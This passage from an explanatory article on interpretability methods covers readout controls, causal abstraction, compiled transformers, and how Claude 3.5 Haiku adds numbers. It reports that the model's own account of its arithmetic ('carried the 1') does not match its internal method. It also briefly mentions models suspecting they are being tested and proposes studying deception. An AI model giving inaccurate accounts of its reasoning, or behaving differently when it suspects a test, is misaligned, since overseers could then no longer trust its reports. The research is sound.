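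Interventions can also appear to succeed when there is nothing to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method that translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, swaps a variable between two runs, and translates the result back. With a flexible enough nonlinear translation, every swap had the predicted effect in language models with random weights, on sentences like the "Mary and John" examples. Those models can't do the task, so the predicted effects must have come from the fitted translation.

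The problem doesn't arise if the translation has to be linear. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler translations were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the translation is informative. Swaps with the Jacobian lens are linear, so the result is not a strong objection to them.

### Controls for a readout

A researcher who sees the words "fake" and "fictional" in a grid might think the model suspects it is being tested. The most useful comparison is usually the same model reading other prompts of similar length and style. If ordinary office emails produce as many such words, the original grid is not evidence of suspicion. A model with random weights is a weaker comparison, because it lacks the associations a trained model brings to any text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only some layers, shuffling labels or using a partly trained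 model. Each comparison tests something different, so researchers need to state which one they used.

The researcher should choose the words, layers and positions before looking at the grid, because a list written afterwards fits whatever appeared. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the example of Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth that could reach the bottom, more than four decades before the moth was found.

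If a person judges the readout, they shouldn't know which prompt it came from. For example, a rater could read a prompt and try to pick its grid out of ten. Over 20 trials, someone guessing at random would get two right on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time.

Any choice a researcher makes while exploring needs a test on new prompts. Bennett and colleagues describe the error of selecting brain-scan voxels because they correlate with something and then reporting that same correlation. The reported correlation is too high because the selection favours voxels where noise happened to strengthen it. Picking the layer with the clearest readout, or the intervention strength with the largest effect, creates the same problem. Researchers can avoid it by making these choices on half of the prompts and reporting results from the other half.

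Comparing a tool with a baseline that uses only the text shows whether the activations added anything. A judge with no access to the model's activations may still suspect a test after reading the blackmail prompt. None of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested beat a text-only baseline. Good reconstruction is not a substitute for this comparison, as the experiment with false summaries showed for natural language autoencoders.

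Readers also need to know how many attempts failed. If a method produces a convincing grid by accident on 5% of prompts, a researcher who tries 50 prompts has a 92% chance of finding at least one. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. Figures like this help readers judge a published example.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

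*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. In this view, an explanation $e$ is a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what it would write if someone removed a particular feature. Its error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question from a stated set, $q(\text{network})$ is the true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation implies, and $D$ measures the difference. For the graph of the Dallas prompt, the questions could be what the model says after swaps of Texas for other states. A paper would then state the questions, the kinds of explanation it considered and the remaining error, with a range that reflects different prompts and random seeds.

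More data can help if the result varies from sample to sample, but not if every explanation the method allows fits badly, or if several incompatible ones fit equally well. Statistics also can't justify a claim that doesn't match the measurement, such as claiming that the model uses a concept when the study only showed that a decoder can find it.

To test a result against chance, the researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ comparison cases and calculates

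$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{comparisons that score at least as high}\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose the grid for a suspicious prompt contains nine words from the list, and 3 of 99 grids for similar ordinary prompts contain nine or more. Then $\hat p = 4/100 = 0.04$. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it wouldn't be convincing if the researcher had tried 20 word lists, because on average one in 20 would pass by chance. A simple correction divides the threshold by 20, giving 0.0025, which takes at least 399 comparison grids to reach.

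In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran standard tests five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. For the test that looks for a concept in a single feature, two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison on this kind of test had a smaller gap, with 0.69 for a random baseline and 0.72 for full training, so a single run of each can't show whether training helps. Two other tests gave lower scores as autoencoders trained for longer, a problem that repeating the tests would not fix.

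*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the objection that the field needs better methods more than better statistics by pointing out that many of the improvements so far, such as simpler decoders and random baselines, were statistical remedies. These checks often need little extra computation, since researchers can reuse stored activations and some comparisons need at most one extra forward pass. The formal notation seems less important than the comparisons and the count of failures, and the paper doesn't expect every study to use it. The paper also exempts exploratory work. Researchers can browse grids freely for ideas, as long as they test those ideas on prompts they haven't looked at.

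## How does inspecting activations differ from inspecting a running program?

Programmers can pause a running program in a debugger, which shows the value of every variable, and look up in the source code what each variable is for. They therefore rarely need comparison cases or significance tests to find out what the program is doing. A recording of a language model's activations can be just as complete, but nobody wrote source code that explains what the activations mean.

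### What a debugger provides

This program adds two two-digit numbers the way children learn to, assuming that the sum is below 100:

```
carry = 0
for each column, starting from the right:
    total = top digit + bottom digit + carry
    write the last digit of total
    carry = 1 if total is at least 10, otherwise 0
```

A program adding 36 + 59 column by column starts with 6 + 9 = 15, so it writes 5 and sets `carry` to 1. The next column gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95. If a programmer pauses the program between the two columns, the debugger shows `carry = 1`. Changing that value to 0 before resuming makes the answer 85. The programmer can predict the effect of such a change for any numbers without trying it, because the code specifies everything that `carry` affects.

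A record of activations differs on each of these points:

| | Program in a debugger | Recorded activations |
|---|---|---|
| Names | `carry`, `total` | Layer 30, position 12, entry 3,071 |
| Meaning of a value | The same in every run | Depends on the other numbers in the vector |
| Control flow | A sequence of steps and branches | The same operations for nearly every token |
| Source code | Describes digits and carries | Describes matrix multiplications |
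| Modules | Functions with stated inputs and outputs | Layers that all add to one shared vector |
| Effect of an edit | Follows from the code | Needs measuring, prompt by prompt |

The software that runs a language model is an ordinary program, so a programmer can pause it in a debugger. Every activation follows exactly from the weights and the text, and a log that includes the random numbers used for sampling also accounts for which token the software drew. But a model with 27 billion parameters performs roughly 27 billion multiplications for each token, and a list of them would account for the output but wouldn't help anyone understand it. Understanding it requires a much shorter description in terms of things like digits, countries or plans, which the list doesn't provide.

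A better comparison may be with a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions, usually without the original variable names and comments. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) attributes this comparison to Chris Olah of Anthropic, with neurons in the role of variables. People can reverse-engineer compiled programs partly because the processor's manual defines every instruction and a memory location usually holds one thing at a time. Neurons have no such manual, and many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

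Control flow is also harder to see. A program that chooses between two methods jumps to different instructions, and the jump appears in the log. A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, so a choice between two methods appears only as some activations being larger than others. (Mixture-of-experts models do choose which blocks to run, but that choice has no label either.)

Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s, long before transformers, that extracted program-like descriptions called finite-state automata from recurrent networks. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them, so a person can follow it by hand.

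### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku also answers 95, but apparently by another method. The attribution graph from Lindsey and colleagues shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, going from "add something near 57" to a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, and then to "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit, going from a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough because any value between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer.

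Nothing in the published diagram corresponds to `carry`. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, "carried the 1" and adding the tens. They also made a graph for the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data, but learns to add through whatever weight adjustments make its answers right, so its explanation need not match its method. The missing carry is weaker evidence than the two paths, because attribution graphs leave a lot out.

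The intermediate features for pairs of digits, such as "6 + 9", may seem a roundabout way to add, but there is a reason for them. Before its threshold, a feature's strength is a weighted sum of its inputs. If those inputs describe the two digits $a$ and $b$ separately, the sum has the form $p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$, and therefore

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature should be active whenever the digits add up to 5. Then $p(1,4)$ and $p(2,3)$ must both be above the threshold. Since $p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$, at least one of the terms on the right must be above it too, so the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single feature can detect a sum in one step, so the model needs features for particular combinations first, whereas a program can compute `a + b` in one instruction.

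The graph does contain something like a subroutine, a piece of code that a program can call from many places. The "6 + 9" feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, where observations usually lasted 38 or 39 minutes. When one started at minute 6, the next number was probably 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so volume 36 should date from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998.

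In a program, calculating a value and printing it are separate instructions, but a language model doesn't separate them so cleanly. When the model is given `(4 + 5) * 3`, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing "9". Other features, which respond to signs that the expression continues, help it use the 9 in the multiplication and write "27".

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

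Researchers can test whether a method recovers an algorithm by trying it on a system whose algorithm is known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Others had already photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record the state of every transistor, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second. They used the start-up of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's three "behaviours".

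Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses it to move data between a few small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. Each part is made of simpler circuits, down to single transistors. A successful method should have led towards this description.

Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, the equivalent of ablation. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, because that game happened to need a part that the other two didn't. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two binary digits, so it would be wrong to conclude that any of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

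They next looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. They found several with a strong relationship, which in a neuron would lead neuroscientists to say it is tuned to brightness. None of the five they illustrated was directly involved in setting the brightness. The relationship probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture differed between stages of the game.

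A statistical method for estimating which parts influence which others was partly right. It detected that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. But it missed the influence in the other direction for Pitfall, and for Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, much as PCA does for activations. Some components closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but identifying them doesn't explain how the chip computes.

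The study is a strong reason not to assume that a complete recording plus standard analysis will produce an explanation. It applies less to the best current work on language models. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that starting a game involves many computations at once, and that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can have a model do this, as Anthropic did when it labelled the addition features by measuring them on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The interventions on the chip also only removed parts of it, whereas researchers can replace one concept in a language model with another.

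A small team designed the 6502 microprocessor in separate parts, so it had a simple description that the methods could have recovered. A neural network may not have one, because training doesn't require it.

### Transformers compiled from known programs

A transformer that runs a known program is a closer test for language-model methods. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces such models from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as feed-forward layers do. Select and aggregate operations choose which positions to read from and average the values there, as attention heads do.

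Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a feed-forward block or an attention head, assigns the blocks to layers and calculates the weights without any training. Every variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable.

One of the examples calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled model has a residual stream of only 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. The other two hold the program's variables, which for the text "xacx" have these values (counting the current token):

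| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A feed-forward part computes `is_x`, and an attention head in the next layer averages it to get `frac_prevs`. A heatmap of this model's residual stream is a readable trace of a program because every row has a name and a fixed meaning. A heatmap for Claude or Qwen has no such labels.

Researchers can test a method for finding a model's variables or circuits by applying it to a compiled model and comparing its answer with the original program. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to write out the RASP program from the compiled weights. The network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote did the same thing as the original, many of them with different code.

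A good score on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones. Tracr's models have no overlap between variables and no rescaling steps, and their weights are very different from those that training produces. Lindner and colleagues made the models somewhat more realistic by learning a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions while preserving the model's computation. The compressed models dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition.

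*InterpBench* (2024) takes this further by training transformers to implement a known circuit, which gives them weights and activations similar to those of ordinary models. This is hard to do. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used the same procedure on 30 more programs and got only eight usable models, because one program took too long to compile and 21 models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

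### When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

Researchers have no known program to compare an ordinary trained model with, so they need a definition of what it means for the model to implement one. The most widely used definition comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Roughly, a model implements a program if changing a part of the model always has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the program.

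"Corresponding" has to be spelled out. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an alignment, which assigns a set of activations to each variable, together with a rule for translating those activations into the variable's values. To test an alignment, researchers copy values between runs, as in activation patching, but do it in the algorithm as well. Let $x$ be the input of one run and $x'$ the input of another, and let $h_V$ be the activations aligned with variable $V$. The alignment passes for this pair if

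$$N\big(x;\; h_V \leftarrow h_V(x')\big) = A\big(x;\; V \leftarrow V(x')\big)$$

where $N$ is the network's answer, $A$ is the algorithm's answer, and the arrow means that the value from the second run replaces the original. The share of pairs that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Copying a value from one run into another can distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answers. Suppose the first run adds 36 + 59 and the second adds 41 + 22. In the column-by-column program, the first column's `total` is 3 in the second run. If we copy that 3 into the first run, the program writes 3, carries nothing and answers 83. A different algorithm might combine a rough size with a last digit. If we copy the last digit into its first run, it gives the number near 92 that ends in 3, which is 93. If we copied the model's activations for the last digit in the same way, an answer of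 93 would be evidence against carrying.

The published interventions are less decisive about whether Claude carries. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9. A model that carried would also answer 98, because 39 + 59 = 98. The evidence that Claude doesn't carry therefore comes mainly from the graph, where the rough-size path starts from the sizes of the two numbers and runs in parallel with the last-digit path.

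The definition concerns how a network responds to changes, not how its weights look. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a small network whose weights the researchers chose by hand to implement a particular algorithm, and notes that even there, looking at the weights gives no insight into whether the network implements it. Real models rarely pass the test on every pair, so researchers accept approximate matches. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this to an older question in the philosophy of science, whether an approximation can sometimes explain better than a more accurate causal account.

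### Many explanations for one small network

Two 2025 papers found that passing this test proves less than one might hope. In the first, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for the first input without the second, or the second without the first.

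Researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to align them with the network that scored 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. So someone who started with either algorithm could have run the interventions, got a perfect score and concluded that the network works that way.

Searching in the other direction didn't produce a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues listed every part of the network that could compute XOR with the rest removed, and found 85 such circuits. There were 45,543 consistent ways to interpret the circuits' neurons as logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit.

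These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so an explanation has few cases to match. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but going beyond four functions didn't reduce it further.

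But when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. They accept that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

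Whether this matters depends on the purpose. If the aim is to predict what a model will do after a particular change, any explanation that predicts it correctly is enough. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. Claiming that a model "really" carries the one when it adds, or really intends to deceive someone, requires more than correct predictions.

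### Why unrestricted translations prove nothing

The other 2025 result is more general. Sutter and colleagues, whose experiments on random networks came up earlier, also proved a theorem. If researchers may use any reversible translation between activations and variables, then every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The proof needs a few conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
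- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps to fit in order.

To see how the proof works, suppose we look for the variable `carry` in a layer where the model hasn't stored it. Every input produces a different activation, so the translation can work out from the activation which numbers the model is adding, then calculate the carry. When we change the carry and translate back, the translation needs an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give. The third condition guarantees that one exists. The network therefore passes the test because the translation calculates the carry and supplies the right activation, even though the layer never stored the carry.

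The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a translation from a limited number of examples, but in practice it was often possible. Sutter and colleagues used a task that compares two pairs of vectors and asks whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear translations, the results were much worse for the third layer than for the first, which seems to show where the network keeps its variables, but this difference vanished with nonlinear translations. They could also align a simple algorithm for the "Mary and John" sentences with small trained models that had never learned to complete them. They had no such success with an algorithm that just copied the first input. Its score stayed around 50% whatever the translation, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of the network that did the translating.

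Philosophers call this kind of problem a triviality argument. Under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost anything implements any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that philosophers had expected causal requirements to prevent this. The theorem suggests that these requirements are not enough unless something also restricts the translation.

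Researchers usually allow only linear translations, which blocks the trick because a linear map can't work out a carry that the network hasn't computed. But this restriction assumes that the model stores its variables as directions. A linear search will miss anything stored in another form, and a search flexible enough to find it may also find things that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to choose how flexible the translation should be. For now, I think a result obtained with a linear translation on new prompts is reasonably good evidence, while a result that needs a large nonlinear translation deserves suspicion until the same method has failed on a random network.

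### Shared directions as programming interfaces

These results don't settle how closely a trained model resembles a program. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda gives a reason to expect at least some order. Many parts of a model can produce the concept of basketball, and many others can use it. A separate encoding for each pair would be wasteful, so training should favour one direction per layer that all of them write to and read from. Nanda compares this to well-organised code with clear interfaces, which let one part of a program use another without depending on how it works inside.

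Nanda also suggests why that direction might resemble the one for writing the word. The parts of the model can use any direction for the concept, as long as they all use the same one. Each training step involves only a few of these parts and may push the concept in a fairly arbitrary direction. If the pushes even slightly favour the direction for the output word, that bias will add up over many steps while the rest cancels out. This is a guess, but it would explain why reading activations with the unembedding works at all.

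If the comparison holds, a single vector should work in many different tasks. The swaps between countries fit this well, since they usually worked whatever the question, but the swaps between number words never worked. Nanda expects some exceptions. If only one part of the model produces a concept and only one other part uses it, the two need not use the shared direction, and a lens built around shared directions could miss the exchange completely.

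Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms. The Jacobian lens belongs to the first group and attribution graphs to the second. In the sum 36 + 59, "ends in 5" is a variable, and the step from "6 + 9" to "ends in 5" is part of the algorithm. Variables alone can be enough for some purposes. For example, it is useful for an auditor to know that a model represents its situation as a test, even without knowing how the model worked that out. But a list of variables doesn't show what the model would do if their values were different, whereas source code does show this for a program.

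### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train models that are easier to read. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A concept can't easily spread over many places when each neuron has so few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

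One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the current position, and the sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

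This is close to an explanation of a program. It names each variable and gives the rule that connects them.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, and the researchers used it to predict mistakes. The model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. It writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A nested list with two opening brackets in eight tokens has an average of 0.25, and a flat list with one has 0.125, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens has an average of only 0.1, so the model is likely to write one closing bracket when it needs two. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

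Both predicted mistakes occurred. The failure on long lists appeared in the extracted circuit, the complete sparse model, and ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high score on the original task, because nobody had selected the circuit for its ability to predict these errors. It also partly addresses the concern, from a later replication, that such circuits may work differently from the full model.

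The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, which took about a day each. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of its main components' 41 connections, so someone might be able to find it without knowing the task. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections, plus more than 1,200 through parts that the description leaves out, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. Some neurons still respond to more than one thing. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights each have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

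Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and OpenAI's researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable ones. To partly get round this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the activations of the two. When they changed the quotation-mark variable in the sparse model and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar change for a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building sparse models this way to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.
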